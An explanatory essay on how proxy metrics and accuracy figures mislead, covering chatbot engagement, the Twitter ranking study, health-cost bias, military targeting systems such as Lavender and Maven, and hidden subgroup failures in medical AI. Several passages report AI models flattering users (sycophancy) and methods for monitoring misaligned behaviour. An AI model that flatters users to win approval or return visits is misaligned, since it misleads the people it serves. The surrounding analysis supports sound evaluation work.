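In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for. It tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but people who come back for flattery are counted too.

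To tell the two apart, a company could randomly give some users a version without the suspect behaviour, such as the closing question, and then measure whether the code ran, whether the user had to ask again, and whether the advice still seemed good a month later. If the behaviour increases return visits but improves none of these results, it keeps people coming back without helping them. It also helps to look at where approval rises. At Meta, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users can seldom check an answer against the facts.

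Comparing heavy and light users is not enough to show that a product causes harm. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI notes that this correlation does not prove causation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) directly compared engagement with user satisfaction in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it ranked by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all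 the tweets in random order, so each person served as their own comparison.

Compared with the plain timeline of latest tweets, the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so it was a success by that measure. Even the average of what people said they wanted concealed the result for politics.

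Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect goal too. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covers only a single moment, so it does not show whether the algorithm has a lasting effect on anyone's views.

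### Health spending as a measure of illness

A proxy can do similar damage in medicine, where the people it fails may never know. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose who should get extra help with complex health needs. It affected millions of patients and predicted each one's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients, who had unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

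The algorithm could have scored perfectly on any test of its cost predictions and still done this. Of two equally ill patients, one might cost $10,000 next year and the other only $7,000, because the second has trouble getting appointments. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit the first and turn away the second, even if the algorithm predicts both costs exactly. Unlike the random error in the simplest model above, this error affects the same people every time, so more data would not remove it.

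The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker and found that predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced the bias by 84%. After the study came out, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

### How to check a proxy

Banning proxies in response to these cases would be unrealistic. Survival after cancer treatment can take years to measure, health need has no single unit, and companies testing driverless cars have counted disengagements partly because deaths are so rare. Even asking people what they want yields a proxy, as OpenAI learned from its thumbs-up data. But an evaluator can still ask for evidence that a proxy tracks the real goal in the cases that matter.

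The most direct check is to measure something closer to the goal in the same test. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long A/B test in which a new ranking of homes raised clicks by 5.3% and also increased scheduled visits to properties. Scheduling a visit takes far more commitment than clicking, so the rise in visits makes it less likely that the new ranking attracted only idle curiosity, although it does not show that sales rose.

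Evaluators should also examine the cases with the highest scores, because a score can correlate with the real goal across all cases yet fail completely among those at the top. For a chatbot, experts could read the hundred replies that users liked best. For a hospital algorithm, they could compare the actual health of patients with the same score, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem.

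A proxy may work for one kind of case and fail for another. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could estimate a model's rate of misbehaviour from public conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's private data. The estimates were usually within a factor of about three of the real rate. But for six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

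A proxy that tracks the real goal before training may stop tracking it afterwards. Meta's heart predictor had its correlation of 0.95 on chatbots that had not been trained to score well on it. Developers should repeat the check on the finished system and keep at least one measure out of training. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes such a measure at OpenAI. Automated reviewers look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, which are about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to inspect. Rewarding models for keeping users cheerful would probably lead to more flattery and make mood a less useful warning.

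## Accuracy claims for rare targets, and the case of military targeting

An accuracy figure can mislead when a system is looking for something rare, even if the figure measures the right outcome. Militaries use software to help pick out people, vehicles and buildings to attack, and most of what it examines is civilian. If such a system is "90% accurate", it might wrongly flag 3,000 or 97,000 people in a large city, depending on what the 90% is a share of.

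### From error rates to the share of correct flags

Suppose a system examines N people, of whom a share b (the base rate) are real targets. It flags a share s of the real targets (its sensitivity) and leaves alone a share c of everyone else (its specificity). That gives N × b × s correct flags and N × (1 − b) × (1 − c) wrong ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

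PPV = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

In a city of 1 million people with 30,000 fighters, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 27,000 of the fighters. It would also flag 10% of the other 970,000 people, or 97,000 civilians. Only about 22% of the people flagged would be fighters.

The developers might have seen a much better result in testing. If they tested the same system on 500 fighters and 500 civilians, it would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, so 90% of its flags would be right, compared with fewer than 3% in a city with only 3,000 fighters.

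The table shows what four different claims of 90% would mean in the city with 30,000 fighters.

| Claim | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of flags are right, and the system finds 27,000 fighters | 3,000 | 90% |
| The system flags 90% of fighters and leaves 90% of civilians alone | 97,000 | 22% |
| The system flags 90% of fighters (no figure for civilians) | 0 to 970,000 | 3% to 100% |
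| 90% of all its classifications are right | 70,000 to 100,000 | 0% to 23% |

The bottom row uses accuracy in its ordinary sense, the share of all people classified correctly. If a system makes 100,000 errors and there are only 30,000 fighters to miss, at least 70,000 of the errors must be civilians wrongly flagged as fighters. A system that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate, because its only errors would be the 30,000 fighters it missed.

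For 90% of its flags to be correct when it finds 27,000 fighters, the system needs a specificity of 99.7%, which is hard to confirm with a small test. Among 300 civilians, a system with 99.7% specificity would flag about one and a system with 99% would flag about three, a difference that could easily be chance. In the city, though, 90% of the first system's flags would be correct, compared with 74% of the second's.

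### What the 90% for Lavender measured

The best-known accuracy figure for a targeting system comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said the system, Lavender, learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

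About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the selections correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists.

The 90% is a positive predictive value, because the sample came from people the system had already flagged. If it held for all 37,000, then 3,700 people were misidentified. The 10% cannot be the share of civilians whom Lavender flagged, because Gaza has about 2.3 million residents and 10% of its civilians would be more than 200,000 people. But a low rate of flagging does not show that the system works well, since more than 98% of the population would have gone unflagged even if all 37,000 flags had been wrong.

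Sampling error makes the figure somewhat uncertain. If the sample had 300 people, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would put the number of people misidentified among the 37,000 between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. Several other problems could matter more.

The 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham reports that they looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a flagged rescue worker as correct. The army's rules allow attacks only on members of an armed group or people directly taking part in hostilities, and the share of flagged people who met that standard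 may have been lower than 90%. However, Abraham sometimes describes the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, which would be a stricter test than affiliation.

The army also changed the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence staff. Accuracy measured at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy among people added at a lower one. Suppose 20,000 people are above the original threshold and 90% of them are correctly flagged. If the army then adds 17,000 people of whom only half are militants, the list of 37,000 contains 10,500 mistakes, rather than the 3,700 expected at 90% accuracy.

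Other errors could arise after the check. Lavender identified people partly through their phones, and B. said most of its mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Abraham's sources also said the intended target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell. Checking a sample of names would not reveal how often this happened.

Finally, the 90% figure covers only the flagged people, not those around them. The officers said that the army usually attacked these men at home and, in the first weeks, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on houses with that many people killed everyone inside, and 90 of the flagged men were militants, 1,100 people would die, about 8% of them militants.

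### What a 20-second review can catch

The officers said that before approving an attack on a junior militant, they checked only that the target was a man. They knew of no women in the groups' military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had probably made a mistake. This check can't catch a man the system has wrongly flagged. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. Another source told Abraham that officers didn't need to be sure about any one target because "statistically it's fine".

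A proper review could achieve far more. In the city of 1 million, suppose reviewers reject 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones. That leaves 19,400 civilians and 25,650 fighters flagged, so the share of correct flags rises from 22% to 57%. A further review of the same quality would raise it to about 86%. This only works if each review uses new evidence, because reviewers who look at the same phone records as the software will tend to repeat its mistakes.

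Lack of time was one reason for skipping such reviews. One officer who defended the practice said there was no time in war to investigate every junior target. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Spending an hour on each person would take 37,000 hours, or a year's work for about 18 people. That is a lot of work during a war, but a large intelligence service could do it.

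### The army's reply and what remains unknown

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its official reply, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that inclusion in it can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the civilian harm expected from that attack. The military says its tools reduce the risk of error, but the reply gives no error rates.

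The two accounts differ on basic facts, including whether an analyst independently examined each target. Part of the disagreement may arise because the reply mostly describes what procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. *Expedient or Reckless?*, an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2024), notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

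Human Rights Watch (2024) found some independent support for the description of how Lavender works. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected links to armed groups. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. But it could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

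The presentation also described the training method, positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the software examples of known or suspected militants and a large group of people whose status nobody has confirmed, and it searches that group for people who resemble the examples. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly count how many civilians the software flags. They have to assume how many militants are in the unconfirmed group or investigate a sample by hand.

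Outsiders still don't know the exact size of the sample, the threshold at the time, the standard of proof or how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. A sample of flagged people also couldn't show how many militants Lavender missed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

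### Object recognition in Project Maven and an Air Force test

Unlike Lavender, which rates people, the US military's Project Maven began with software that recognises objects in images. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an article in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in an early combat trial, citing the news site Defense One.

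Bloomberg reported in 2024 on the 18th Airborne Corps, an army unit that had used Maven in live-fire exercises. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. Computer vision has improved since then, so these figures may understate what current versions can do.

The overall 60% also depends on the mix of test images. If the software scored 70% in clear weather and 30% in snow, it would average 60% on a test with three clear images for every snowy one, but only 30% in a campaign fought entirely in snow.

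If the 60% and 84% are the shares of real objects recognised, they are sensitivities and do not measure false alarms. Suppose 10,000 sections of satellite imagery contain 10 missile launchers. At 60% sensitivity, the software finds six. If it also flags 1% of the empty sections, it raises about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 6% of its flags are correct. Raising sensitivity to the analysts' 84% would increase that share only to about 8%, whereas keeping sensitivity at 60% and cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase it to about 86%.

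Despite these figures, analysts may still do better with the software than without it. If the two made mistakes independently, only 6.4% of the objects (0.40 × 0.16) would be missed by both. In practice, snow and camouflage make the same objects hard for both, so the benefit would be smaller, and the combined results would include false alarms from both.

In a US Air Force test, an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time, but its own confidence was 90%, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Defense One reported his remarks in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's training data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost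 directly above.

A confidence score is useful only if it matches the results, so about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. In this case, about 25 were correct, so an operator who trusted the score would have expected 10 errors per 100 answers instead of about 75. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for detecting targets. The failure also occurred in a test of an experimental program, and tests are meant to find such failures.

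The problem is hard to fix by collecting more data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes such failures to training on too narrow a range of viewpoints and conditions. Photographing an adversary's missiles from every angle is harder for an air force than filming more pedestrians is for a driverless-car company. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, but if the test images are artificial too, they may contain the same errors.

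### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and Iranian state media reported 182.

Investigators and officials have described stale data more consistently than any other failure. In a July 2026 CNN report carried by KEYT, sources said the military had hit the school by accident, at least partly because it had outdated intelligence and believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

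People also had chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites another CNN finding, from three sources, that the military's target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

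In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the explanation that it was hit by accident during an attack on a neighbouring military site. This does not necessarily contradict the account of stale data, because a crew can hit the building it aimed at even when the people who chose it are wrong about what it is. Such a mistake would not make the attack lawful. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even if nobody deliberately targeted children, the military clearly failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions.

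The role of AI is less certain. The US used the Maven Smart System, a broader platform that grew out of Project Maven, to plan strikes in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

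Bloomberg later published a more specific account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven included it in its recommended sites for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so there was no public official account of how much Maven's recommendation mattered.

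On this evidence, more accurate object recognition would not have saved the school. Even if an image model had correctly identified a building at the right coordinates, the record attached to those coordinates would still have been wrong. The relevant error rate is the share of targets on the final list that no longer match their records, and the military has not published that figure.

Even a very low error rate produces deaths when the target list is long. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count that the US struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. If 99.9% of them had been correct, at least 13 would still have been wrong. Striking one school by mistake lowers the accuracy score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

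### Whether AI makes targeting errors more or less common

Human Rights Watch says positive unlabelled learning may be good enough for recommending television shows but is inadequate for deciding whom an army may lawfully attack. The laws of war require armies to presume that a person is a civilian, but an innocent habit, such as changing phones, can count against someone in a suspicion score. Human Rights Watch also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust software even when other evidence contradicts it.

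The Israeli military, by contrast, said its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, in a statement to the Washington Post quoted by The Jerusalem Post. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Even the analysts in Bloomberg's comparison were wrong 16% of the time, but recognising objects in images is only one part of targeting. Neither military has published the share of its targets that turned out to be wrong with and without AI, so outsiders cannot check whether the tools helped.

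AI targeting systems could lower the share of strikes that are wrongful and still lead to more wrongful strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. If the old process struck 100 targets a day and 4% were wrong, it made four mistakes a day. A new process that cut the error rate to 2% but struck 1,000 targets a day would make 20. Comparing the two processes therefore requires both the error rate and the number of strikes.

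Others put the main blame on commanders. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. RUSI's commentary similarly argues that AI could make targeting more precise but that Israel seems to have used it more for speed. Air Force Times cites a report that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

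This argument is strong, because people decided to accept 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and to ignore a warning about old intelligence. But by the officers' account, the 90% result persuaded the army to stop examining each person Lavender flagged. If so, the accuracy figure helped create the bad practice, and evaluators can't treat the two as separate problems. The same system would have been much less dangerous if each flag had only started an investigation.

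AI could also help to catch mistakes. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Suppose 130 of 13,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and the check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 760 alarms, of which 117, or 15%, would be right. That share is lower than the 22% in the city of 1 million, but the check could still be worthwhile, because a correct alarm can stop a strike on a school and a false one takes up only some of an analyst's time.

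## Checking subgroups: lessons from medical AI

As the face classifier showed, overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a system can fail badly on a small group and still score well. Suppose a scan reader is right about 99% of ordinary patients but only 60% of those with a rare tumour, who make up 2% of the test. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 98.2%. If it got every rare tumour wrong, it would still score 97.0%. Measuring accuracy separately for each group exposes the problem, if someone has labelled the right groups and tested enough cases in each.

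### A classifier that relied on chest drains

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

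The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients doctors had already diagnosed and treated. This is an example of hidden stratification, poor performance on an important subgroup that the test data do not label.

Suppose a test includes 100 collapsed lungs, and a system catches 76 of the 80 with a drain and 12 of the 20 without. Its overall sensitivity is 88%, but it would be 60% in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet.

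The researchers also tested a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses. A detector of abnormal bone and joint X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the researchers doubted that this gap mattered clinically, because the disease is seldom an important or unexpected finding.

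Developers can avoid the drain problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. Its AUC was no lower for patients without a drain, within a margin of 0.05.

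Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels. The largest drop came in patients who were lying down or half sitting. They were the only subgroup tested without its own training label, but collapsed lungs are also harder to see in those patients. Oakden-Rayner co-wrote the study, which adds some weight to the result, but Seah worked for the company that sells the system, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

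### Choosing groups and counting cases

An evaluator should choose the main groups before seeing the results and start with those where an error would do the most harm. For a collapsed-lung detector, the list might look like this.

| Basis for the split | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Clinical severity | Small, large and tension pneumothorax |
| Condition | With and without a drain, with and without broken ribs |
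| Site | Each hospital, each type of X-ray machine |
| Patient type | Age, sex, standing or lying down |

The next step is to count the cases used to calculate the measure. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, and even a large subgroup may include too few of them for a reliable estimate. In the test by Seah and colleagues, 2,277 X-ray studies had no chest drain, but only 39 of them showed a tension pneumothorax, so any claim about how well the system finds untreated tension pneumothorax depends on those 39 cases.

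Small counts need an interval. If a subgroup has 20 patients with the disease and the system misses 2, the observed miss rate is 10%. The simplest 95% interval is 10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), which runs from −3% to 23%, and a negative miss rate is impossible. Wilson's interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

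With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this gives (0.196 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 2.8% to 30.1%. The system might miss anywhere from 1 patient in 36 to nearly 1 in 3. With 20 misses in 200 cases, the interval would be 6.6% to 14.9%.

Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If a system works equally well for everyone, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.25% here. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a Wilson interval for each subgroup, compares the subgroup with all other patients and applies this correction to the results. At the 0.25% level, the interval for 2 misses in 20 widens to between 1.6% and 43.5%.

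The correction reduces false alarms about groups but makes real gaps easier to miss, and missing a real gap is the worse mistake when errors can kill. "No significant difference" in a group of 20 is hardly evidence of safety. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, makes the related point that an audit is a measuring instrument and can fail without anyone noticing. Seah and colleagues took the safer approach of using a non-inferiority test, which a subgroup with too few cases would normally fail.

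Checking a subgroup can require many cases. Under the sample-size formula for A/B tests, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 2% one requires about 140 patients with the disease in each group. If 1% of patients have the disease and the subgroup makes up 5% of patients, a hospital would have to test about 280,000 people to find 140 in the subgroup. Collecting known cases from archives, as Seah and colleagues did, is much quicker. This works for measuring sensitivity, but the artificially high base rate inflates the positive predictive value. If the cases don't exist, the hospital should record the subgroup's miss rate as unknown and have a doctor keep reading those scans.

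Nobody can check every possible group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 subgroups, because each characteristic can be present, absent or ignored (3¹⁰ − 1, leaving out the group of all patients). A practical compromise is to base approval on a short list of groups chosen in advance for potential harm, explore other groups freely, and check whether any alarming results hold in new patients. Subgroup checks also need good labels, since the health-spending algorithm would have passed even a check by race if the check had tested only its predictions of cost.

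### Finding groups that nobody listed

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for unlabelled subgroups. In the first, schema completion, specialists write a fuller list of subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly, which is how the hip-fracture gap was found. This takes a lot of work and can't reveal a group the specialists left out. In the second, error auditing, an expert searches the system's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. An auditor can easily overlook a pattern that appears in only a few cases.

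Algorithmic measurement uses software to cluster cases that the model processes similarly and pick out the clusters with high error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the problem. The method was little use on the bone and joint X-rays. Metal implants, which made abnormal images easy to detect, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

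Later methods have done better. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) clustered chest X-rays and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the right answer (1 for disease, 0 for none). The method found the drain shortcut again. It also suggested a new one, in which the model treated heart-monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, the loss of air from part of a lung. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images sampled from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the images from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best.

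This work also helped explain why such models perform differently on men and women. In one collection, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. Labelling patients by sex had revealed the gap but not its cause, and in earlier research, training on equal numbers of men and women had not removed it.

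These methods produce hypotheses that people still have to check. Olesen and colleagues labelled the cables themselves, without specialist training, in samples of 100 images. Drains and cables are visible, but if a cluster differs in a way nobody can see, an evaluator may know that the model fails there without knowing which future patients are at risk.

### Failures at new hospitals

A model that uses a shortcut may do well until it reaches a hospital where the shortcut no longer works. Researchers had found it reassuring that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can hold on average but reverse for most patients.

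Researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a method called OODSelect to search for a subset of the new images that made this correlation as negative as possible. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the familiar data tended to be less accurate on these images. Models that were better overall did worse on some groups of patients, including those with some conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest.

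In a small example, model B is more accurate than model A at the first hospital, and the second hospital has 1,000 patients.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 770 patients | 539 (70%) | 508 (66%) |
| Correct among the other 230 | 92 (40%) | 184 (80%) |
| Correct overall | 631 (63%) | 692 (69%) |

Model B wins overall because it is so much better on the smaller group, but it is worse for 77% of patients.

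Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one set of models and tested it on others, to guard against finding a negative correlation only because the method searches for one. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficult images alone don't explain the result. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the data.

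MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlation alone shows something weaker, a tendency across many models. A hospital choosing between two models should still compare them on each group of its own patients.

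*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also reports uneven losses in a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. When the model moved between hospitals, it lost 6.1% of its accuracy on average, but 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the data. Part of the loss came from an error in how the researchers had extracted one variable. After they corrected it, shifts in the patient data no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

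How much performance a model loses at a new hospital also depends on the task. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that develop medical prediction models, found that sepsis models kept only 41–63% of their score at a new hospital, while models for another hospital task kept almost all of theirs. The Epic sepsis model, discussed in the section on weighting errors, is a well-known example of this loss in practice.

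### Why AUC cannot be averaged over groups

Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by how many patients with the disease each group contains. Overall AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, including those from other groups, so it isn't an average of the groups' AUCs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows how misleading overall AUC can be as a result. One of its examples is equivalent to three hospitals of equal size, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, where a system gives these risk scores.

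| | Healthy patients | Sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Hospital 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Hospital 3 | 12 | 13 |

Within each hospital, the AUC is a perfect 1.0. But a sick patient at hospital 1 scores lower than a healthy patient at hospital 2 or 3, and a sick patient at hospital 2 scores lower than a healthy one at hospital 3. The sick patient scores higher in only six of the nine possible pairings of a sick patient's hospital with a healthy patient's, so the pooled AUC is 0.67. A second system with an AUC of 0.71 everywhere would have a lower AUC in every hospital but a higher one overall. Its AUC would also be lower on every combination of two hospitals, so testing hospitals in pairs would not reveal the reversal.

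Such a system could be dangerous despite perfect results in each hospital. If all three hospitals raised an alarm at any score above 7, hospital 1 would miss every sick patient, and the other two would get alarms for everyone. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold doctors will use. The pooled AUC matters if the hospitals rank all their patients in one list. If each hospital ranks only its own patients and sets its own threshold, the separate AUCs are more useful.

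Movahhedrad and colleagues found some reversals in real data, though they do not claim that reversals are common. They compared 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers were, using 11,019 answers from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method outperformed the other on every task separately but did worse on some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting the scores so that each task had the same distribution removed all 66 reversals, but this adjustment can also discard real differences in risk between groups.

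### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across a specified set of groups. For the scan reader at the start of this section, it is 60%, whatever share of patients has the rare tumour. When missed disease is the main concern, the lowest sensitivity across those groups is more useful.

Improving results for the worst-performing group does not have to lower average accuracy. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tested ways of combining models that detect toxic online comments and reported results for eight demographic groups. Its method beat a leading alternative by 2.0 percentage points in the worst-performing group and was also more accurate overall.

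The measure depends on who defines the groups, so a developer can improve the score by merging a weak group with a strong one. Chance also affects the score. If a system catches exactly 90% of cases in the long run in each of 20 groups, and the test includes 20 cases per group, there is a 94% chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 80% or less. A report should give the number of cases in the worst group and an interval for its sensitivity and, if possible, test that group again on new cases.

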